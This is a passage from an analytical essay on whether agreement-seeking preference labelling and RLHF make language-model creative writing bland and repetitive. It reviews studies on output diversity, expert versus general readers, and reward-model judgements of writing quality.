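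If readers disagree about a bold poem whatever it is compared with, a strict agreement filter removes all of its comparisons, leaving no clear evidence that the poem is good. Its score then depends on what the reward model has learned from other text. A reward model trained mostly on summaries and factual answers might score clear, conventional wording highly in poems too. Even without clear evidence, a reward model may score two poems far apart, since those tested in *Diverging Preferences* gave widely different scores to the two responses in many pairs on which annotators disagreed.

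*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a strict filter narrows the data. Three AI evaluators scored responses for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and the researchers kept only those that all three rated clearly good or clearly bad. Only 3.45% of 54,236 responses passed. When the researchers grouped the original responses into 200 clusters by meaning, the selected set covered 184 of them, compared with 187 for a random set of the same size. The selected responses also shared slightly more wording with one another than the random ones did. A model trained on the selected set scored 7.50 out of 10 on a general chatbot test, compared with 7.10 for one trained on the random set.

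The loss of variety was small for such a severe filter. But the evaluators were judging separate qualities, so their agreement meant that a response was good or bad on all of them, not that people with different tastes liked it. The variety figures also describe the training data, and a model trained on varied data can still write repetitively.

### Choosing annotators who agree

Selecting annotators by agreement narrows the range of tastes more directly. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose safe poems and 40% always choose bold ones. An annotator who prefers safe poems then agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 60% of the time, and one who prefers bold poems about 40%. If the developer dismisses the quarter of annotators with the lowest agreement, everyone dismissed will prefer bold poems. Of every 100 annotators, 75 remain, and 60 of those (80%) prefer safe poems. At a β of 0.1,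 the bold poem's share of the output falls from 1.7% to 0.0001%.

If the low scorers had been clicking at random, dismissing them would have improved the data without narrowing the range of tastes it represented. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this ambiguity when explaining HelpSteer2's two-point limit, which they chose to balance noise against the amount of data kept.

Selecting for agreement could even favour less generic writing, depending on whom the annotators have to agree with. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared how 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of excerpts, one by an expert human writer and one by an AI model. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers leaned towards the AI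 text. Agreement on writing quality was higher among the trained readers (kappa of 0.41) than among the general readers (0.08).

Selecting for agreement would reward different writing depending on how a developer measured it. A developer who picked the group with higher internal agreement would choose the trained readers, and the reward model would learn to favour the human excerpts. If the developer instead scored everyone against the overall majority, they would probably dismiss many of the trained readers, because the general readers outnumbered them by 18 to 1.

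### Which mechanisms need consensus labelling

Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, can affect ratings from a single annotator. Zhang and colleagues measured it in the original HelpSteer, where only one person rated each response. Majority voting would strengthen it, as it would other biases that annotators share. With three independent votes, the more familiar response would win 63% of comparisons instead of 59%.

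Amplification occurs even when each pair gets only one vote and different people judge different pairs, as they did for most of InstructGPT's data. It could even occur with one annotator who chose the safe poem 60% of the time and the bold one otherwise. An annotator with a firm preference would leave even less variety, because the model would learn to write that person's favourite nearly every time, though that favourite might be far from bland. The compromise that favours the plain poem arises only when the data combine people with different tastes.

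Selecting for agreement is the only mechanism that requires consensus-seeking labelling, because a developer must compare people's answers to find contested pairs or unusual annotators.

| Mechanism | What the model drifts towards | Possible with one annotator? | Needs consensus-seeking labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Text that the base model already finds likely | Yes | No |
| Amplification of majorities | The more popular response, whether bland or bold | Yes, if that person's choices vary | No, but voting and filtering strengthen it |
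| Selection for agreement | Depends on which pairs and people the developer removes | No | Yes |

A developer who stopped filtering would therefore still face the other two mechanisms. To measure what filtering adds, the developer could train one model on filtered pairs and another on an equal number of unfiltered pairs, with the same β, and compare the variety of their responses. If the model trained on filtered pairs wrote less varied text, the developer could then retrain it with a larger β. A larger β would restore the lost variety if the filter had only widened the gaps between scores, but it could not replace missing evidence about which unusual poems are good.

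## What the evidence shows about sameness in model writing

Language models give unusually similar answers to open-ended prompts. The evidence that human feedback causes this is weaker, and nobody appears to have tested whether labelling for agreement makes it worse.

Sameness means that the responses in a set resemble one another too closely, so it differs from blandness, which a single response can have. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) print a story that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote when told only to "write a story". Its hero, Elias, keeps a lighthouse of black obsidian and tends a captured nebula instead of a lamp. The idea is not bland, but about half of the 20,000 stories they collected from four models contain a lighthouse, which someone who read only one story could not notice.

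### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured sameness on 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of about 26,000 real requests to chatbots. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt from each of more than 70 models. They compared the responses using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Cosine similarity then measures how close two lists are, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated texts.

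A model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' responses also resembled one another, with average similarity from 0.71 to 0.82 for each pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a plot of the results seemed to show two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

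Jiang and colleagues also collected 18,750 human ratings of single responses and 12,500 human comparisons, 31,250 judgements in total, with 25 annotators for each item. Scores from reward models, AI judges and ordinary language models tracked the average human judgement less closely on items where annotators disagreed. Jiang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that models train mainly on examples with higher agreement.

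However, the correlation would fall on contested items whatever the training data. When votes on a pair split almost evenly, the average preference is close to zero, so average preferences vary little within a contested subset. If a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with human judgements overall, the correlation would drop to about 0.28 in a subset where human judgements varied half as much, even if the model's errors were no larger. The result is therefore weak evidence that training on agreed examples makes reward models worse at judging contested ones.

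### The reanalysis

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these claims on new responses from 15 models and on the original responses from 43 models. The same kind of plot, made from the new responses, showed about six clusters for time, not two. The two dimensions of such plots captured only 25–41% of the variation, depending partly on the topic. Every clustering method the researchers tried on the fuller data also found more than two clusters.

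They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A response could contain several metaphors, so the shares can overlap:

| Time compared to | New responses, 15 models | Original responses, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The responses about time use one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the responses are hardly more varied than it implied. Time is also a favourable example for the original claim, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

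Their broader objection is to the comparison with unrelated prompts. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief express different ideas, but both are short texts about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, which answer the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. By comparison, 61% of same-prompt pairs passed it when Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

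The original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. This comparison may understate the effect, because the pairs with different ideas also came from models, and any writing style that models share would have made those pairs more similar.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study collected no human responses. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and many might do so again if asked for a metaphor. A fair comparison with human responses is hard now because people can have an AI model answer for them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected most submissions were AI-generated.

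### Comparison with human answers

A later study found human answers in an existing dataset. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, for which volunteers had written about three answers each. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models and measured similarity with the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues:

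| Source of the two answers to a prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Even answers written by different people have a similarity score of 0.657, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. But answers from different models were more alike than those from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque.

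The gap between one model and several people is larger, at 0.20, but harder to interpret, because one person who answered the same prompt 50 times would probably repeat a lot too. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from many other people but may consult only one model, so the model's repetition matters even if an individual would repeat as much.

Length could also distort the figures, since the models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones. To check this, Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters and measured how many four-character sequences two responses shared. Overlap was 0.268 between responses from one model and 0.130 between responses from different people, almost the same as before the cut. They did not report this check for different models, so the fairest comparison in the table, 0.750 against 0.657, is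 less thoroughly tested.

According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after accounting for differences in response structure.

Variety alone is not a sign of good writing, and incoherent text can count as an improvement in a study that measures diversity but ignores quality. The smallest Gemma models looked unusually varied in Japanese and Basque, but Davey and colleagues found that their text had broken down into incoherent strings.

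### Elias and the lighthouse

The repetition is easier to see in stories than in similarity scores. Hamilton and Mimno worded a request for a story in five ways and sent each version 1,000 times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

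These words are rare in human fiction. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, and "Elara", another favourite, almost never appeared in the novels. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the prompt alone, even though writing a novel differs from answering a bare request for a story. A simple account based on typicality bias also explains it poorly, because a preference for familiar text should favour common names.

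Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of OLMo 3, whose developers publish it. The data used after pretraining included 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later stages:

| Training stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Learning from preferences | 6,876 | 8.0% |
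| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The rising share suggests that preference data may be a cause, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the preferences did not favour lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno do not settle on a cause, but they suggest that models may learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which would leave Elias as a safe choice.

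Banning a model's favourite words does not stop it from repeating itself. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. When they banned common names, the models repeated new ones instead, and fewer than half as many of the names were ones that real people have. It worked better to have the model write each story with blanks for the names and propose several sets of names, from which a program chose one while penalizing names used in earlier stories. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

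This approach works because sameness is visible only across many stories. A model that writes one story at a time has no record of how often it has already used the name Elias, and neither does an annotator who compares two stories. An annotator could reasonably prefer the story with a lighthouse in each comparison without wanting every story to have one.

### Measuring blandness

Blandness is harder to measure. One partial measure, which can be computed from a single story, is how well a language model can predict each word. By this measure, training made the stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied 7–9% less surprising per token in the OLMo-2 family of models and 24–25% less surprising in the Zephyr family.

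A predictable story is not always dull, though. Text can be surprising because it is original or because it makes no sense, and models trained only to predict text produce a lot of nonsense. Small AI judges often can't tell the two apart, although readers can. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two texts was more creative, one trained judge chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time. All the judges were more accurate when asked which text was "better".

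Model responses can also repeat the same ideas in different words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had versions of Olmo 3 write 16 stories for each prompt. In the version trained to reason before answering, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 before training to 0.80 after it, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader might find each story well written but still tire of the repetition.

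### When variety disappears during training

Developers usually train a base model in stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then learns from preference pairs, often through DPO. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If human preferences were the main cause of sameness, most of the variety should disappear at the preference stage.

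Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning after each stage for two versions of Olmo 3, and for others that skipped the first two stages. The figures are averages over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
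| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both of the full versions. The loss at DPO depended on how much variety was left after SFT. The Think version had learned from the answers of only two other models and had little left. The Instruct version had learned from a broader set of examples and lost another 23 points at DPO.

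Other comparisons also show that SFT matters but differ on how much preference training adds. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested four models from two families on Infinity-Chat prompts. The responses were already very similar after SFT, and later stages raised the similarity only modestly. Nearly the same prompts produced the most uniform answers at each stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a significant drop in diversity at every stage, including DPO, in a preregistered test on OLMo-2.

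Larger models also have this problem. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base models with their finished versions on stories that began "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger finished models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. Asking the finished models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

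### Whether fine-tuning creates sameness or reveals it

Fortier and colleagues argue that the preference for certain answers is already present in the base model. When they gave the base version of Llama 3.1 the start of a metaphor about time, it produced many different comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of completions.

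Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach a base model a new metaphor. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples, including one that began "Time is a sandwich", the model never used the sandwich metaphor and still used a river metaphor 48% of the time. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data repeated it five to seven times. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies existing tendencies more easily than it introduces new ones.

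However, the opening "Sure! Happy to help." may simply lead a base model to imitate chatbots, whose text is now common on the internet. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. If so, some of the sameness in new base models may come from the training of older chatbots.

Fine-tuning can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues divided how often two of a model's answers matched by how often two people's did. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on survey questions, so their answers matched more often than people's. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human examples moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below.

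Springer and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary fine-tuning data, where more examples made stories less varied. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning moves a model's output towards the level of variety in its examples. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many people, while developers often use answers from a few AI models. Nobody has yet shown that the same remedy works for stories, which have far more possible answers than a survey question.

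### How much human feedback explains

The large loss of variety at SFT counts against the view that preference training alone causes sameness, but human feedback could still have contributed indirectly. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 was trained partly on answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. If that feedback had narrowed their writing, Olmo 3 would have picked up the narrowness at SFT, before its own preference training.

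The loss at DPO is not clear evidence about human taste, because human annotators did not choose the winners in Olmo 3's preference pairs. Most of the pairs came from a method that treats a stronger model's response as better than a weaker model's, and GPT models judged some of the others. The figures still show what preference training can do.

Evidence on whether RLHF makes a model's writing less varied is mixed. Kirk and colleagues, cited by Skobelev and colleagues, found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference on general instructions.

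Some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers to programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the loss came from removing different kinds of mistakes. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% remained. Fortier and colleagues cite a study by Shypula and colleagues in which models trained on preferences could be more varied than base models once low-quality responses were excluded.

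For stories, higher quality came with less variety. An AI judge preferred the trained Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. A trained model would therefore be the better choice for a user who wants one good story, but might not be for someone who needs 16 different ones.

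After training, models can still move away from their most common answer when asked, though perhaps not very far. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

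### The untested role of agreement

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of consensus-seeking labelling. No published experiment appears to have changed only the agreement threshold or the rule for combining votes, then measured both the variety and the quality of the trained models' writing.

The closest study on combining votes measured toxicity rather than sameness. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses, with about three people rating each response. They trained models on five versions of the ratings: every rating, the majority answer, the average, one person's answer, and only the responses everyone agreed on. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did.

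That advantage may partly reflect the amount of data. The version that kept every rating had 5,475 of them, while majority voting gave at most one label for each of 1,761 responses. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so the consensus version kept only about 260. Ali and colleagues also set the models to always give their most likely response, which suits a test of toxicity but cannot show how much a model's responses vary.

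Yao and colleagues controlled for the amount of data, but they used AI evaluators instead of people and did not measure the variety of the trained model's writing. Their filter required the three scores to be all high or all low, and it also limited how far they could differ. A model trained on the same number of responses selected without that limit scored 7.20 on the chatbot test instead of 7.50. The high-or-low requirement already kept the scores within three points of one another, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a large change in agreement.

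Studies with human annotators usually measure accuracy or win rates, not how similar a model's answers are. Nie and colleagues compared training on unanimous pairs with training on all pairs, but they measured how well reward models predicted people's choices. *RE-PO* (2025) gives more weight to MultiPref annotators it estimates to be reliable, which raised one model's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. A model could achieve that gain by writing the same popular answer more often, which a win rate doesn't measure.

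Developers already select for agreement in creative writing. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs of stories that several AI models had voted on, using only the pairs with high agreement. This filter may have removed careless judgements, or stories that readers would have argued about.

Researchers could test this properly with MultiPref, which has four human judgements for each of more than 10,000 pairs, by building training sets of equal size with different levels of agreement. They would then need to sample many stories per prompt to measure sameness, and have people read individual stories to judge blandness. They would also need several training runs for each set, because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored contested pairs decisively even when trained on every vote, and the effect of the labels may be small compared with the variation between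 runs.

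## Expert judgement as an alternative

Developers could ask fewer, better-qualified people instead of seeking agreement among ordinary annotators. This makes most sense when a response has flaws that most readers miss. Suppose an expert judges a medical answer correctly 90% of the time and an ordinary annotator 60% of the time. Even if the ordinary annotators' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five would be right only 68% of the time, and it would take about 40 of them to match the expert.

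Surge AI extends the argument to poetry. Because poetry has no known answers, this extension requires evidence that trained readers notice things other readers miss, and a reason to think those things make the writing better or worse.

### Two groups of readers and the same excerpts

The best evidence comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from US postgraduate creative writing programmes. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the intended content.

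This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt. Three of the 28 writers and 19 of the study's 516 general readers judged which excerpt in each pair was better written. No writer judged their own work, and nobody knew which excerpts came from AI. For a second test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors, which gave 90 more pairs.

| AI excerpts from | Readers | Odds ratio for AI | Share of choices for AI | Kappa |
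|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted models | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned models | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned models | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that readers favoured the human excerpts. The paper describes the trained readers' ratios as six- to eightfold preferences, which overstates them. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. Since a reader must choose one or the other, the second odds are the inverse of the first, and the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so trained readers chose the human excerpt about 2.8 times as often as the AI one.

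That is still a clear preference, but pooling the votes would hide it. If a developer combined all 22 votes on each pair, the AI excerpts would win about 53% of them.

The low kappa among general readers is not in itself a reason to prefer trained ones, because a developer can compensate by asking more people. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

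The Spearman-Brown formula, with kappa as a rough value for the reliability of a single reader, gives a panel reliability of 0.68 for three trained readers and 0.62 for 19 general readers. The two panels were therefore about equally reliable, but they favoured opposite sides.

### What each group noticed

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, also analysed the explanations that the 28 trained writers and 131 general readers had to give for their choices. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. The writers gave longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and whether the imagery served the theme.

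Some general readers complained about the style that the writer was supposed to imitate. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. Two trained readers, meanwhile, both criticized one excerpt in the style of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

Independent evidence suggests that trained readers were responding to something real in the text. The researchers ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Among the prompted excerpts, a rise from 0 to 1 in the detector's score cut the odds that a trained reader would choose the AI excerpt by a factor of about 7.5. General readers showed no such aversion. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the trained readers' choices.

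Fine-tuning removed most of these signs. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained readers tended to prefer the fine-tuned AI excerpts to the human ones. They had apparently objected to habits of the prompted models rather than to the lack of a quality that only human writers can provide.

The detector results show that trained readers react to features that other readers miss or do not mind, but the results cannot establish that a passage with those features is worse.

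### Shared schooling

The trained readers might have agreed because they had learned the same rules. Twenty-seven of the 28 had taken or were taking a master's degree in writing, and the other had a doctorate in English. All had taught undergraduates to write. The human excerpts they preferred were also written by others in the group, so a style common in writing programmes could explain both their agreement and their preference.

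Chakrabarty and Dhillon recall two slogans from the history of these programmes. "Show, don't tell" fits the complaint about over-explaining, and "Find your voice" fits the praise for a distinctive narrator. Two people who have learned the same rule will agree on where a text breaks it, whether or not following the rule improves the writing.

The fine-tuning results rule out the simplest version of this objection, that the writers just favoured their colleagues' work, but they leave open the possibility of a shared taste, because the fine-tuned models learned from prize-winning authors whom writing students are likely to admire. Agreement was also higher when the trained readers leaned towards AI (0.67) than when they strongly preferred human writing (0.41), so their level of agreement does not indicate which kind of writing is better.

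A better test would compare expert judgements with a standard that the experts had not set. One attempt uses 90 poems, 30 each from the magazine *Poetry*, mid-level magazines, and an online forum for beginners. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ et al., 2025) reports the ratings that earlier researchers collected from non-experts. Their ratings of quality correlated at −0.33 with the standing of the venue, so the non-experts tended to rate the beginners' poems higher. They also tended to find the beginners' poems more typical of poetry (−0.37), as one would expect from people biased towards the familiar.

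Sawicki and colleagues treat the venue where a poem was published as the true measure of its quality, and compare this to the ranking of scientific journals. But editors chose the poems for *Poetry*, so publication there is also an expert judgement. The study shows that non-experts disagree with editors, and the two groups would explain that disagreement differently.

When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained readers and revealed which excerpts came from AI, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. One worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability" and chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Even trained readers may therefore fall back on a general reader's standards, particularly after reading many excerpts in a row.

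### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists faced the same problem in measuring creativity. Teresa Amabile's solution, published in 1982, was the Consensual Assessment Technique, which counts a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". Appropriate observers are people who know the field, such as poets for poems. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries describe this as accepting that such judgements are subjective and staying neutral about the criteria. They note that others have called the technique a "gold standard".

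A researcher using the technique asks people to make something open-ended, such as a collage or a short story. Several experts then rate all the products independently, without knowing who made them. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* adds that the experts must see the products in random order and compare them with each other, not with an outside standard. The experts receive no definition of creativity. The final score is usually the average of their ratings.

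The Consensual Assessment Technique uses agreement among experts as its evidence, so it does not substitute expertise for agreement. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, explains that agreement between the judges is enough, even if they cannot say why a product is creative. In the terms used for feedback data, the technique treats reliability within the right group of judges as validity.

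The reliability figures usually reported for expert panels can also make individual judges seem to agree more than they do. According to Sawicki and colleagues, panels average around ten judges, and researchers accept a reliability of 0.7 or more and often report 0.7 to 0.9. These figures measure the reliability of the panel's combined ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ten judges reach 0.7 when the typical correlation between two of them is only 0.19, and 0.9 when it is 0.47.

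General readers could pass the same test, since about 27 of them would reach a reliability of 0.7 even with a kappa of 0.08. A developer who applied the technique to human and AI excerpts could therefore get an acceptable figure from either group, although one group would favour the human excerpts and the other the AI excerpts. The result would depend on which group counts as the appropriate observers, which the agreement figure cannot determine.

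Researchers define "expert" loosely. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience scored 431 stories as the experts. Five non-experts also scored each story, the minimum number the paper gives for reliable non-expert ratings.

### When experts disagree

The trained readers of literary excerpts agreed moderately well, but experts in other fields sometimes hardly agree at all. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had experts score about 300 product ideas that AI systems had based on patents. Every expert had worked in the relevant field for at least five years. Technical experts also needed peer-reviewed publications, and business experts needed experience in consulting or developing new business. All of them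 used the same written scoring guide. Krippendorff's alpha for ideas in two of the three fields was:

| Quality scored | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Customer need | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Experts agreed less about technical validity than chance would predict, even though it sounds like the most objective item on the list. They agreed more about innovativeness, which sounds like a matter of opinion.

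Part of the explanation is that some experts were stricter than others, which lowers alpha even when they rank the ideas in the same order. An AI judge also usually predicted an expert's new scores better when it was given that expert's earlier scores than when it was given other experts' scores. This suggests that individuals had fairly stable standards.

Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed more about which ideas were above average. For each pair of experts, they divided the number of ideas that both placed above their own median by the number that at least one did. Some results reached 0.71, but others were close to 0.33. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about one third on average, whereas chance agreement gives an alpha of zero. The lower results are therefore weak evidence that experts shared a view of the best ideas.

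Experts disagree about biomedical material as well as business forecasts. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, had three biomedical experts with doctorates judge whether each AI answer to a clinical question stated certain required claims, for example that a longer delay before a drug is associated with higher mortality. Alpha was 0.53 overall. It was 0.75 for questions on sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology, 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology.

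The figure for immunology rests on only 16 judgements of claims, so it could easily have come out much higher or lower. All three experts labelled every question in this sample, so some were probably working outside their own specialties. A doctorate in biomedicine may not be specialised enough for judging an answer about immunology.

Redpine sells the search tool that the report evaluates, but the authors were strict with themselves. Before the experts began, the authors set minimum alphas of 0.80 and 0.667 for two versions of the labels. The experts fell short of both, so the authors declined to call their AI judge adequate, although it matched the experts' majority on 90% of claims.

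Choosing promising annotators does not guarantee agreement on fiction either. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers selected seven English and psychology students from 70 applicants and trained them to judge 60 pairs of AI stories. Their alpha was 0.07, about as low as kappa among the general readers of literary excerpts. The researchers checked how long each student took and the effect of leaving each one out, and concluded that the students disagreed because they were weighing different qualities, not because they were careless.

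The stories may also have been too similar in quality to separate. The researchers note that earlier ratings of psychological depth were more reliable when the stories differed more. Experts may therefore agree when comparing a clichéd excerpt with a good one but disagree about two competent stories. As models improve, developers will have more pairs of competent stories.

### Reader profiles

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for differences in taste across five existing datasets covering 101 readers and 1,471 stories. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and changes in emotion. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict their choices and recorded which features it relied on most.

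The readers fell into two groups, which the researchers call surface-focused and holistic. The surface-focused readers, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and varied vocabulary. The holistic readers, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm and shifts in emotion. The labels are unfair to the surface-focused readers, since sentence rhythm is as much a surface feature as vocabulary.

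They suggest that these profiles explain why studies of AI writing reach opposite conclusions. The share of comparisons that favoured AI varied enormously between datasets:

| Readers | Human writing in the comparison | Comparisons favouring AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses by average writers | 58% |
| Literature students | Stories by writing students | 23% |
| Critics | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
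| Critics and professional writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2% |

The table shows a serious problem with this explanation. The experts compared AI text with work by much better writers, so they might have preferred the human stories even if they shared the business students' taste. The two profiles could also partly reflect differences between the sets of stories, because each reader's model was trained only on stories from one dataset.

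Two results suggest that the readers themselves also differed. The literature students fell into both groups even though all the stories they rated answered the same prompt. However, only two students rated each story, so they did not all read the same ones. The explanations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected show a similar contrast between ease of reading and voice or imagery, among people who had read the same excerpts.

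### Reward models and expert labels

If experts notice qualities that ordinary feedback data misses, a reward model trained on ordinary data should predict their choices poorly. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in genres from poetry to advertising. They first removed responses with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven expert annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant good enough to publish.

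Four ordinary reward models picked the experts' preferred response 52.7% of the time on average, although reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench. Fourteen general language models from 2025 averaged 53.9% as judges. The best result, 81.8% in English, came from a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing.

Ying and colleagues conclude that current reward models mainly learn to detect errors. But the average score of the four models understates how well they do on writing. One was built for mathematics, and another reached 62.6% in English, well above chance for 1,200 pairs. The mathematics model and a much larger general model also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

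The expert labels are also less certain than they seem. A pair needed agreement from two of three annotators, but when three people each prefer one of two responses, at least two always agree, so the rule could exclude a pair only when someone gave both responses the same score. Length may also have indicated which response was preferred in some pairs. The researchers aimed to match length within pairs, but in English the preferred responses varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.

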